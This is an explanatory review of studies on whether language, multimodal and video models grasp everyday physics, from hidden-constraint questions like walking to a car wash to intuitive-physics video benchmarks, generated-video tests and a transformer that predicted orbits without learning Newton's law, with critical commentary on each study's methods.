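Only DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had a higher selectivity than the human raters. Its lead was 0.009, far smaller than the statistical uncertainty in its score, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.92. The human score is also somewhat too high, because the study used the same ratings to drop any scenario that divided the raters, which removed some of their mistakes. A safer conclusion is that the best model did about as well as careful people on questions they find clear.

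Selectivity weights the two kinds of mistake equally, although one may matter more to users. Somebody who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while somebody who walks to the car wash to get the car cleaned has to go back for it. For some uses, then, a model that assumes a constraint when unsure may be better. But acting on an absent constraint can also be expensive, as when somebody hires a van to move a lamp.

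The models still missed presence constraints fairly often. On average, they chose the right action in 73% of those cases, compared with at least 92% for each other kind of constraint, such as a tool that can't do the job or a shop that has closed. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

### How distance competes with the constraint

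Li and colleagues also measured how strongly the distance and the constraint each affect the answer. They used seven models that anyone can download and run, which let them read off the exact probability of each answer. They asked about a car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, and then about a coffee shop at the same distances, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. For each distance d they calculated a score:

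s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model favours walking. If the constraint settled the matter, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance. In six of the seven models it was positive at short distances. In all seven, the car-wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but lay lower, by a roughly constant amount δ:

s(d) for the car wash ≈ s(d) for coffee − δ

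The constraint made walking less likely at every distance but didn't rule it out. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, for example, favoured walking for coffee until the distance reached 5 kilometres. For the car wash, it switched to driving at 2 kilometres, so it would still have favoured walking to a car wash one kilometre away.

Only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But it had only a weak preference for walking to begin with. For coffee 10 metres away, its score was +0.9, meaning it gave "walk" about 2.5 times the probability of "drive". The constraint lowered its scores by 2.5 on average, less than in some of the models that failed, but enough to make them negative. In Wunderlich's test, which used different wording and also required a reason, the same model chose "drive" just once in ten tries.

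These scores record the answer a model would give immediately, before writing out any reasoning, so they may be a poor guide to models that reason at length first. Most of the models made the mistake of favouring walking when the car wash was close. The similar shape of the curves is not a mistake in itself, because a sensible person would also be surer about driving at 100 kilometres, where the distance is a second good reason to drive, than at 10 metres.

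When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, or the distance somebody had to carry a heavy purchase, the constraint had a bigger effect. Most of the six models in this test gave the right answer at every value. Their competence is still approximate, because a lower price or a shorter distance than those tested might change their answers.

### Impossible tasks hidden among numbers

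Real requests for help are often longer than one line and contain more distractions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called SaliTrap, built from 1,145 tasks that can't work, each containing numbers that could lead a chatbot to start calculating. In one, a user wants to move 300 kilograms of sand by hand in a funnel, at most 8 kilograms per load, and asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost at 8 yuan each. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out through the hole in the funnel. In another, a user plans to study hard the day after tomorrow to raise their mark on an exam that has already taken place.

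A model passed if it identified the problem and declined to plan around it. Of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, at 54.8%. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 45.5%, eight models were below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 had the lowest rate, at 8.8%.

These figures don't estimate how often chatbots make such mistakes in everyday use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They selected tasks that produced failures. Four strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the two that later scored highest, took turns attempting the drafts. If one spotted the problem too easily, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the draft to hide the problem better. A fair sample of ordinary requests would contain far fewer impossible plans, and most of those would be easier to spot.

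The grading was strict as well. Suppose a chatbot warned that sand would run out of the funnel, then worked out the 38 trips in case the user meant to block the hole. Many people would find that helpful, but it would probably have counted as a failure. GLM-5.1, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, identified the problem early in 44% of its answers but still went on to do what the user asked. Answers that contained no objection are clearer failures, and they made up 29% to 60% of each model's total.

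Wu and colleagues found that models did worse on tasks that contained more numbers. Those tasks may also have been harder in other ways, but a cleaner comparison by Li and colleagues had a similar result. In a separate set of 500 questions, they wrote 19 scenarios in three versions each, with a strong, medium or weak misleading detail. A strong version might put the car wash 50 metres away, and a weak one two miles away. Across 14 models, accuracy rose from 70% with the strong detail to 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one. The hidden constraint was the same in all three versions, so not knowing about it can't be the only reason the models missed it.

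### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model could fail such questions because it never learned that funnels leak or that a car wash needs a car, or because it learned this but doesn't use it when responding to the request. Wu and colleagues argue for the second explanation. For each of four models, they took the cases in which it had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked again in three ways: with a hint that the task might be impossible, with a statement that it was a trap, and with the story removed, so that the model only had to judge a bare claim about, say, funnels and sand.

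With the story removed, the four models answered satisfactorily in 90% to 97% of these cases. They did about as well when told about the trap. The hint alone worked in 99% of GLM-5.1's cases but only 60% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

Wu and colleagues conclude more from this than it supports. They re-questioned the models only where the models had already noticed the problem, and so had already shown that they had the knowledge. They left out the cases where a model raised no objection at all, which is where knowledge would most likely be missing. The bare claim also contains the relevant fact, so a model could do well by agreeing with whatever it read. Mixing in false claims, such as that a funnel holds sand well, would have shown whether the models were judging the claims or just accepting them.

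Jo's experiments on the car wash are narrower but more convincing, because they include cases in which the model had shown no sign of noticing the problem. With no other instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking 20 times out of 20. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases. Jo admits that this question nearly gives the answer away, but a model that didn't know the car has to be at the car wash would have had trouble using the hint.

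In another version, Jo told the model which car the user drove and that it was parked in the driveway. The model recommended driving only 6 times out of 20. In yet another, Jo left out those facts and told the model to describe the situation and the task before recommending an action. It recommended driving 17 times out of 20. All 17 of those answers described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three failures described it as getting the person there. The instruction contained no facts about cars, so the model must already have had the facts it needed.

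Li and colleagues got a similar result when they added the missing condition to their questions, for example by stating that the couch was far too heavy to carry. Meta's Llama 4 Scout went from 80% to 97% correct. Adding an irrelevant remark of the same length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made no difference. A model trained on so much text had very likely already learned that couches are heavy.

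For familiar facts like these, then, the better explanation is that chatbots have learned the facts but don't use them. That may not be true of less familiar facts, such as what a strong magnetic field does to a compass, which also comes up in SaliTrap. The finding is evidence against the view that language models fail because text can't teach them such facts. It is weaker evidence against Marcus's view that they lack a stable record of the things around them, since a system that kept track of where the car was, and checked that record before answering, would detect that the car was still in the driveway. The finding also doesn't help users much because, as Marcus and Davis said of GPT-3, nobody can tell in advance which wording will work.

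### Do instructions to check the plan help?

If models have the knowledge, an instruction to use it might be enough. Wu and colleagues put a sentence before each SaliTrap task telling the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions could do the job. GLM-5.1's score rose from 26% to 57%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13% to 43%. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that called all plans impossible would get a perfect score. These gains could therefore come from better judgement or from more frequent objections.

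Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models, using their pairs, which let them tell the difference. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by more than chance could easily explain. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps improved it by 0.04. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions left pA almost unchanged and raised pR by 0.05, so the model became slightly worse at telling the two versions apart.

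Another instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable and consider whether the answer would still work, did much more harm. With it, DeepSeek R1 applied absent constraints far more often. Its pR rose by 0.31 and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its pA hardly changed, so testing only the questions with a constraint would not have revealed the harm.

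The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other. Li and colleagues' four models already answered between 87% and 100% of the questions with a constraint correctly, so they had little room to improve on those, whereas Wu and colleagues' two models started very low. The instructions and tasks also differed. To find out whether Wu and colleagues' instruction helps, someone would need to test it on workable versions of the same tasks, with a bucket in place of the funnel.

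Researchers would also have to be careful about the grading. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers while it could see a note describing the original constraint. On questions without the constraint, it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong. When they removed the note, it graded all of the answers correctly.

An instruction that works in a test may stop working in a product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe the situation and task first, and it answered the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100. Jo then placed the same instruction inside the much longer prompt for an interview-coaching service. The model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another. Jo's explanation is that the longer prompt also included an instruction to lead with specifics, so the model tended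 to answer before reasoning. One response recommended walking, then correctly worked out that the car had to be there. Jo never tested a version in which walking was right, so the perfect score might partly reflect a greater tendency to say "drive".

### How the newest models do

Scores on broader tests of everyday reasoning have risen quickly. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. According to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. One 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 17.8%, about the same as guessing among six options, and o1-preview scored 41.7% later that year. Gemini 3 Pro Preview later reached 76.4%. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led with 81.9%, according to Doroshenko's newsletter. The website Tabbit lists more recent scores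 of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, both above the human average.

That average comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, sampling error alone could easily move it five points in either direction, more than the models' lead of about three. So the best models now do roughly as well as those nine people. The total also mixes physical questions with social ones and trick wording, so it doesn't show how well the models handle the physical questions.

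Some models now avoid the original mistake, at least for short questions. The five models that always answered "drive" in February can't have learned this from the viral post, because their training ended before it appeared. Later models may have seen the question and its answer. But Li and colleagues' pairs in July used other situations, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still got every question with a presence constraint right. GPT-5.4 got fewer than half right. Every model still sometimes applied constraints that weren't there, and even the best made this mistake 12% of the time.

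Long requests full of numbers are still harder for chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered every question with a constraint in Li and colleagues' test, but it raised no objection to 41% of the impossible tasks in SaliTrap. Neither study included Claude Fable 5.1 or any version of GPT-6 Astra, so we can't tell from the improvement on SimpleBench whether the newest models would notice the hole in the funnel.

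## Can video models tell possible events from impossible ones, and generate possible ones?

Researchers test a chatbot's knowledge of funnels or car washes through its written answers. Babies can't answer in words, so psychologists developed the violation-of-expectation test, which compares their reactions to matched possible and impossible events. Researchers have since adapted it for AI systems that learn from video.

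In 1985 the psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tried the method on five-month-olds. They first showed each baby a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until the baby lost interest. Then they placed a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped against it. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the whole half circle as if the box had gone. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already got used to the full swing. This suggests that they expected the hidden box to still be there.

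To test a video model, researchers prepare two clips that differ in a single event. For example, a ball rolls across a floor and passes behind a screen. In the possible clip it comes out on the other side, and in the impossible clip it never reappears. (The ball might have stopped behind the screen, so a stricter version would lift the screen to show nothing there.) The model gets the pair right if its measured surprise is higher for the impossible clip, so chance performance is 50%.

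A network could also pass by a shortcut, for example if its surprise is higher whenever less is moving. To prevent this, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) groups its clips in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path, and a brick blocks the path in two of the clips but not in the other two. With each layout, the ball changes course in one clip and rolls straight on in the other. Rolling straight on is impossible with the brick and normal without it, so a model that reacts only to the type of motion gets half the pairs wrong.

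### How V-JEPA's prediction error measures surprise

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of Meta's V-JEPA 2, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. LeCun is a co-author, and V-JEPA follows his approach.

V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns video into a latent representation, and a predictor, which estimates missing parts of that representation. During training, software takes a clip of up to three seconds and hides large blocks of the picture. The encoder processes what remains, and the predictor estimates the latent representation of the hidden blocks. A second encoder, which has access to the full clip, supplies the correct answer. Training reduces the difference between the two:

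error = ‖ p(f(visible part)) − g(hidden part) ‖₁

Here f is the encoder, p is the predictor and g is the second encoder. The bars with the subscript 1 mean adding up the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. The second encoder has no training of its own. Its parameters are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's:

new g = α × old g + (1 − α) × f

Because α is very close to 1, g changes only a little at each step. Without something like this, the encoders could reduce the error to zero by turning every clip into the same list of numbers.

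Nobody tells the network what an object is. After training, Garrido and colleagues fix its parameters and move a window along each test clip. V-JEPA receives the first C frames in the window and predicts the latent representation of the next M frames. The surprise at time t is the gap between this prediction and the representation of the frames that actually follow:

S(t) = ‖ p(f(the C frames from time t)) − g(the next M frames) ‖₁

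They average S(t) over each clip, and the clip with the higher average counts as the one V-JEPA picked as impossible. In the ball example, the two clips produce the same errors until the ball should come out. If the network has learned that hidden balls keep rolling, its prediction at that point fits the possible clip better. If it predicts an empty floor, the impossible clip fits better, and V-JEPA gets the pair wrong.

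The gaps in surprise between possible and impossible clips are small. On object permanence, the principle that things continue to exist when hidden, possible clips had an average surprise of about 0.56. The impossible clip in each pair exceeded the possible one by about 0.008 on average, or a little over 1%. Possible clips differed from one another by more than that, since some scenes are harder to predict than others. So V-JEPA does far better on matched pairs than on single clips. On object permanence, its error rate was 0.3% for pairs but 19% for single clips, even when Garrido and colleagues used each clip's highest surprise, which suits single clips better than the average. People made errors on 24% of single clips, so V-JEPA still compares well. But events outside a laboratory don't come in matched pairs, so the error rate for single clips is a better guide to how useful V-JEPA's surprise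 would be there.

### Scores by physical principle

Garrido and colleagues used three existing tests. IntPhys and GRASP consist of simulated scenes, and InfLevel-lab consists of real footage. The largest V-JEPA model got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab.

To test individual principles, they trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA and compared them with 20 untrained networks, whose parameters were still random. The table shows the average percentage of pairs each group judged correctly, for the principles on which V-JEPA did significantly better.

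| Test | Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Objects persist when hidden | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Objects move along continuous paths | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Objects keep their shape | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Objects persist when hidden | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Objects move along continuous paths | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Objects pushed off a support fall | 98.1 | 58.4 |
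| GRASP | Objects dropped in the air fall | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Objects do not change motion by themselves | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel-lab | Objects persist when hidden | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Untrained networks, which have learned nothing about falling objects, scored 58% on GRASP's support clips. The possible and impossible clips must therefore differ in something other than physics, so the untrained score is a fairer baseline than 50%.

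V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity and solidity in InfLevel-lab. The InfLevel-lab results are probably due to V-JEPA's limited memory, since it processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. When something drops into a cup, for example, the model has no access to the earlier clip that shows whether the cup has a bottom. The collision results are harder to explain. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate was too low, that collisions are rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

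The results also depend heavily on how a test presents a physical principle. Two groups of GRASP clips both test whether unsupported things fall, but V-JEPA scored 98% when something pushed an object off a platform and 75% when the object was dropped. So a single score for "gravity" is weak evidence of how a model would do in new situations that involve gravity. The scores are also somewhat too high, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that worked best for each principle. They did this for the other models too, and V-JEPA's scores fell only modestly when they used the same number for every principle.

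The other models did much worse than V-JEPA. VideoMAEv2, which trains in a similar way but predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks overall. So did two multimodal models, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On individual principles, all three were level with the untrained networks or slightly above them, except VideoMAEv2 on solidity and collisions and Qwen2-VL on colour constancy and support. The comparison with V-JEPA is fairer for VideoMAEv2, which took the same surprise test, than for the multimodal models, which had to say in words which of two clips was impossible. Gemini declined to choose in 10% to 15% of cases, for example by answering that both clips were plausible. These answers counted as errors, so its chance level was below 50%.

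Garrido and colleagues conclude that the key is to predict in a learned latent space instead of in pixels. A later result weakens this conclusion. Bordes and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the V-JEPA study, tested more models on the original IntPhys. VideoMAEv2 scored 59%, but Nvidia's Cosmos scored 85%. They class Cosmos as a pixel predictor because it generates video and predicts a representation designed for rebuilding the picture. V-JEPA 2 scored 87%, below the original V-JEPA's 98%.

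The results are better evidence that a network can learn such principles without the built-in knowledge of objects that Marcus and Davis want AI systems to have. Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA on only 128 hours of unique instructional videos, and it got more than 70% of IntPhys pairs right on every principle. The choice of video mattered more than the amount. When they trained it only on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing or uncovering something, it scored close to chance.

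### IntPhys 2 and the return to chance level

Because V-JEPA had nearly reached the maximum on IntPhys, Bordes and colleagues built a harder version. IntPhys 2 has 1,416 clips, made with the video-game software Unreal Engine, and tests four principles:

- permanence: objects go on existing when hidden
- immutability: objects keep their shape and structure
- continuity: objects move smoothly and do not jump from place to place
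- solidity: objects do not pass through one another

In every scene, something goes out of view, sometimes because the camera turns away and back. Easy scenes have plain surroundings and brightly coloured shapes. Medium scenes have more varied backgrounds and textured shapes, and hard scenes have realistic objects among clutter. Bordes and colleagues also withheld the answers to a separate set of 344 hard clips.

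| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Main set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 54.0 | 58.5 | 59.4 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA | 52.0 | 53.0 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Cosmos | 46.0 | 52.0 | 48.1 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 46.0 | 58.5 | 52.7 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.7 | 54.8 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | 96.2 | 97.8 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 92.4 |

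Even these scores overstate the models' ability. Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run in each column, except for the held-out set. Guessing on all 1,012 clips in the main set 12 times and keeping the best result would give a score of about 52.6% on average. On the held-out set, where each model was run only once, V-JEPA 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored just above the range that guessing would usually produce.

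V-JEPA 2 reached 75% on continuity with a moving camera, but that score comes from the best run on a small group of clips. With a fixed camera, it reached only 58%. People scored at least 90% on every principle with either kind of camera.

Bordes and colleagues name memory as a likely cause of V-JEPA's errors on IntPhys 2. Objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2 than in the earlier tests, and V-JEPA works on short windows of frames. If an object went out of view before the window began, the network has no information about it, even if it has learned that hidden objects persist. Multimodal models also miss part of the clip, because they receive only a sample of its frames, yet most of them did worse when Bordes and colleagues gave them more frames.

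A robot that loses track of a cup behind a cereal box will knock it over whether the cause is poor memory or a poor grasp of physics. But the cause determines what to fix, and a longer memory is a more ordinary engineering goal than a new way of learning about objects.

### Failing to see and failing to judge

A model can also give a wrong answer about physics because it has misread the video. For example, it may mistake a ball rolling left for one rolling right, then correctly work out where a ball rolling right would go. Researchers can separate errors of perception from errors of physical reasoning by checking how the model describes the scene, letting it look again more closely, or removing the video to see how much it contributed to the answer.

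Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoPhyBench*, first asked multimodal models ordinary multiple-choice questions about thousands of real clips, with and without the video. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 98% right with the video and 95% without it, so the wording of most questions was evidently enough. A model can use the text alone to answer a question that mentions an apple and a drop. A high score on such a test is therefore evidence of verbal knowledge and almost no evidence of vision.

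They then wrote tasks in which the answer choices are pictures. In one, a model sees the start of a clip and picks the next frame from six options. GPT-5.4, which had done well on the questions, was right only 37.5% of the time, where chance is 16.7%. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 70.5%, and many smaller models that anyone can download scored close to chance. In a second task, models put four later frames in order, and a random guess has a 1 in 24 chance of being right. GPT-5.5 scored 40.5%, and ByteDance's Seed 1.8 scored highest, at 46.5%.

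Zhu and colleagues describe these failures as a lack of physical grounding, but some of their examples are weaker evidence of that. In one, a hairdryer blows at a piece of paper, and the right answer is the frame where the paper starts to flutter. The model chose a frame where the paper had already flown far away. The paper would end up there eventually, so the mistake is about timing. Models received just eight frames of each clip, which makes fine timing hard to judge. Zhu and colleagues also compare the models only with guessing, so it is unclear how well people would do on the same eight frames.

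The most recent test, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), has 522 questions about photographs and videos whose answers people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Some of the questions are about social situations or patterns. Twenty people answered 93.1% correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of 25 models, with 53.6%. It also scored 53.6% on the physical and spatial questions alone, where people scored 94.9%. The models are improving fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 30.0% overall.

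Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra scored only 6.6%, so these questions require vision. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to errors in perception, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction it faces, and 41% to failures to work out something the picture does not show, which they call latent inference. They attributed only 5% to bad reasoning about facts the model had got right.

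The boundary between the first two groups is debatable. The most common single cause of error, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue, which Guo and colleagues count as latent inference. If it counts as perception instead, about three quarters of the errors are perceptual. The remaining latent-inference errors, such as misjudging how many things are hidden or how something has moved, are closer to what psychologists mean by everyday physics.

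Guo and colleagues also let some models crop, enlarge and re-examine the pictures with software tools. On a subset of 388 tasks, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 31% to 51%. Across the four combinations of model and tools, errors from missed cues fell from 154 to 110, and errors about size and fit fell from 137 to 105. But the models mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space almost as often as before (101 times, compared with 102). Guo and colleagues point out that enlarging a flat picture can't restore its lost depth. However, the people who scored 93% saw the same flat pictures. They could infer depth because they knew how big things are and how they block one another from view. The models seem to lack some of this knowledge of physical space, or at least fail to use it.

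Overall scores can also hide a specific weakness. GPT-6 Astra scored nine points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on the test as a whole, but on questions about what someone or something could physically reach, it got 22% right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 59%. The test had few questions of this type, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The scoring seems sound. Claude Opus 5 graded all the answers and could have favoured Anthropic's models, so Guo and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google regrade a sample. The three graders agreed more than 95% of the time, and the researchers found no sign that Claude Opus 5 favoured its own answers. The number of frames affected scores more than the choice of grader did. GPT-6 Astra scored almost 18 points higher on the video questions with up to 500 frames per clip than with 10. Many tests supply only a few frames, which can make a model look much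 worse at physics than it is.

### Comparing generated video with real footage

A model could pass a violation-of-expectation test if its prediction were only slightly closer to the possible clip than to the impossible one, but a video generator has to produce the whole event and get details such as a ball's position right in every frame.

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, introduced a test called Physics-IQ, which covers solid objects, fluids, optics, magnetism and heat. They filmed real experiments and had video generators continue each clip from its opening, or from a single frame of that opening. The opening might show a finger about to tip the first domino in a row. Software marks which parts of the picture change in the real and generated continuations. It then compares where, when and how much things moved, and also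 compares the pixels directly.

Motamed and colleagues filmed every experiment twice, because no two real runs are identical and a generator shouldn't lose points for differences that nobody could predict. A generator would score 100% if its video differed from the real one no more than the two real takes differed from each other.

None of the generators reached a third of that. OpenAI's Sora was among the lowest scorers, although its videos were the hardest for a multimodal model to tell apart from real ones. Motamed and colleagues conclude that looking realistic and obeying physics are separate abilities. Training helps explain why, because it reduces error across the whole picture. If a falling ball covers one pixel in a hundred, a network can do well by getting the wall, floor and light right, even if it puts the ball slightly off its correct path. Viewers make a similar mistake, since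 they notice a melting face more readily than a ball that falls too slowly.

The scoring compares generated video with real footage, so it can penalize a video that is physically possible. A video in which the dominoes fall correctly but start half a second late will match the footage badly, while one in which hardly anything moves may avoid some of the penalty. A low score therefore shows that the generator did not predict this particular event, but the event it produced may still be possible. A possible event is enough for entertainment, but a robot that uses generated video to predict the result of a push needs to see what would actually happen.

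### Balance, levers and inertia

Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsMind*, test models on specific laws of mechanics, using three kinds of tabletop experiment that they filmed and simulated. In the first, an object hangs or rests according to its centre of mass. In the second, a lever tips or balances under weights. The third tests inertia, for example by quickly pulling a sheet of paper from under an object, which should stay almost where it was. Mak and colleagues asked multimodal models multiple-choice questions about these scenes, and had video generators continue the scenes from the first frame and a description. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

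On the questions, GPT-5 scored highest on centre of mass (70%) and levers (76%), and OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on inertia (85%). Models again made some visual errors, such as misreading the small labels that give the weights. They also made some errors of judgement, such as comparing two weights without checking that both were on the lever.

The generators did worse. Pyramid Flow did best among them, with its lever ending in the right state 48% of the time, followed by Sora 2 at 40%, Google's Veo 3.1 at 35% and LTX-Video at about 5%. Mak and colleagues put the chance level at 50%, so LTX-Video's score is too low to be explained by guessing. A generator also fails if its lever bends or never settles, even though it hasn't predicted that either side is heavier, so some of these failures may not be about balance.

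The test is too small to rank the models reliably. Most of the lever scores match a whole number of successes out of 20 or 21, which suggests that most models had only that many attempts. Pyramid Flow's score matches 10 out of 21 and Sora 2's matches 8 out of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

For centre of mass, Mak and colleagues measure how well the generated object overlaps with the real one. They divide the area that the two shapes share by the total area that they cover together:

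overlap = shared area / combined area

Sora 2 had the highest overlap on real footage, at 0.167, where 1 is a perfect match, and Veo 3.1 had 0.019. LTX-Video had the lowest overlap, at 0.005, but did best on a second measure, the distance between the centres of the two shapes, with an average of 76 pixels. The two measures disagree so much that neither is a good guide to whether a generator has learned about balance. For example, a thin object that comes to rest at the correct angle but slightly to one side would have almost no overlap.

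The inertia results have a similar problem. Mak and colleagues report how often the generated object moves in the same direction as the real one. Scores range from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. But an object that should stay still has no meaningful direction of motion, only small jitters. Their examples are more informative, since Sora 2's object stayed roughly in place after the sheet of paper was pulled away, while LTX-Video's rose into the air.

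Mak and colleagues also compared real and simulated versions of the centre-of-mass scenes. GPT-5 answered 70% of the questions correctly for real footage and 35% for simulated footage. Several other multimodal models showed smaller drops, while a few did slightly better with the simulations. IntPhys and IntPhys 2 consist entirely of simulated scenes. People find those scenes easy, so the scenes are not misleading in themselves, but models that have learned mostly from real pictures may do better in real settings than these tests suggest. Most of the generators, however, had higher overlap for simulated scenes, which have plain backgrounds and clean edges.

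### What Veo 3 can do without special training

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer et al., 2025) reports more encouraging results for generators. The researchers gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, from which it generated an eight-second video. They tested it this way on many tasks it had not been specifically trained for, such as outlining the objects in a picture, showing how materials behave, using a tool or finding the way through a maze. Veo 3 managed a wide range of these tasks and did better than Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier.

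These results are compatible with the poor scores on PhysicsMind. Wiedemer and colleagues want to show that video models can do such tasks at all, and they point out that success by any sufficiently capable model is enough for that. Mak and colleagues instead measure how often a generator is right on a fixed set of scenes. A generator may sometimes show a lever tipping correctly and still be wrong more often than right.

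It is also unclear how much of Veo 3's success comes from training on video, because a language model rewrites the user's instruction before the video generator receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the language model probably solves some of the tasks, and they treat the two models as one system. If the language model has already written that the heavier side of a lever goes down, the generator only has to draw it. The video is then poor evidence that the generator learned how levers work from footage, though this does not matter to someone who only needs a correct video. To test what the generator learned, researchers would have to turn off the rewriting, or record the rewritten instructions and exclude every task whose answer appears in them.

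## Does learning to predict produce physical laws or shortcuts?

A video generator that shows a lever tipping correctly may have learned a general rule about balance, or many separate facts about how levers in videos tend to move. The two would give different results only on levers unlike those in the training videos.

Falling objects show the difference in numbers. If air resistance is negligible, an object dropped from a height h reaches the ground after a time

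t = √(2h / g)

where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. Suppose a network sees only drops from between one and three metres. It could learn this law, or it could learn that a fall takes 0.29 seconds plus 0.165 seconds per metre. Within that range the shortcut is never wrong by more than about 0.02 seconds, so training hardly favours the law. For a drop of 20 metres, the law gives 2.0 seconds and the shortcut gives 3.6.

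Commercial video generators are hard to test this way because outsiders seldom know what was in the training videos, so they can't tell which scenes are unfamiliar to the model. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that generators capture regularities consistent with physics, such as objects generally falling, but do not enforce physical laws. *Apple-π* (2026) tested how well video models follow particular laws and found that they did worse on scenes that combined several laws than on scenes that involved only one, such as gravity. This is only weak evidence of shortcuts, because each stage of a combined scene starts from the position and speed at the end of the previous stage, so small errors would build up even in a system that had learned every law approximately.

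To get clearer evidence, researchers train their own small networks on data from a world whose rules they know, then test them on tasks that require those rules.

### A network that predicted orbits but not forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose planetary motion because people learned to predict it before they could explain it. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to much else:

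F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between the sun and a planet, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

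Next, they trained the network further to predict forces, using the orbits of our own solar system and supplying the true force at 1% of the points. A network that had already learned something like Newton's law should need only a few examples, but this one predicted the remaining forces badly. The same examples were enough for a simple program to do well when it had the true positions, velocities and masses and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases.

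In a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, they applied symbolic regression to the network's predictions. This is a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. For one sample it returned

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not include distance at all, so the sun would pull equally hard on a planet anywhere in the solar system. Five samples gave five different formulas, three of which left out distance. When Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on the simple program's predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

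The paper goes further than its result when it concludes that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples were drawn at random from one network's predictions on one set of test cases, so a search that returns a new formula each time has probably not found any that fits well. A safer conclusion is that the network's forces followed neither Newton's law nor any other short formula the search could find.

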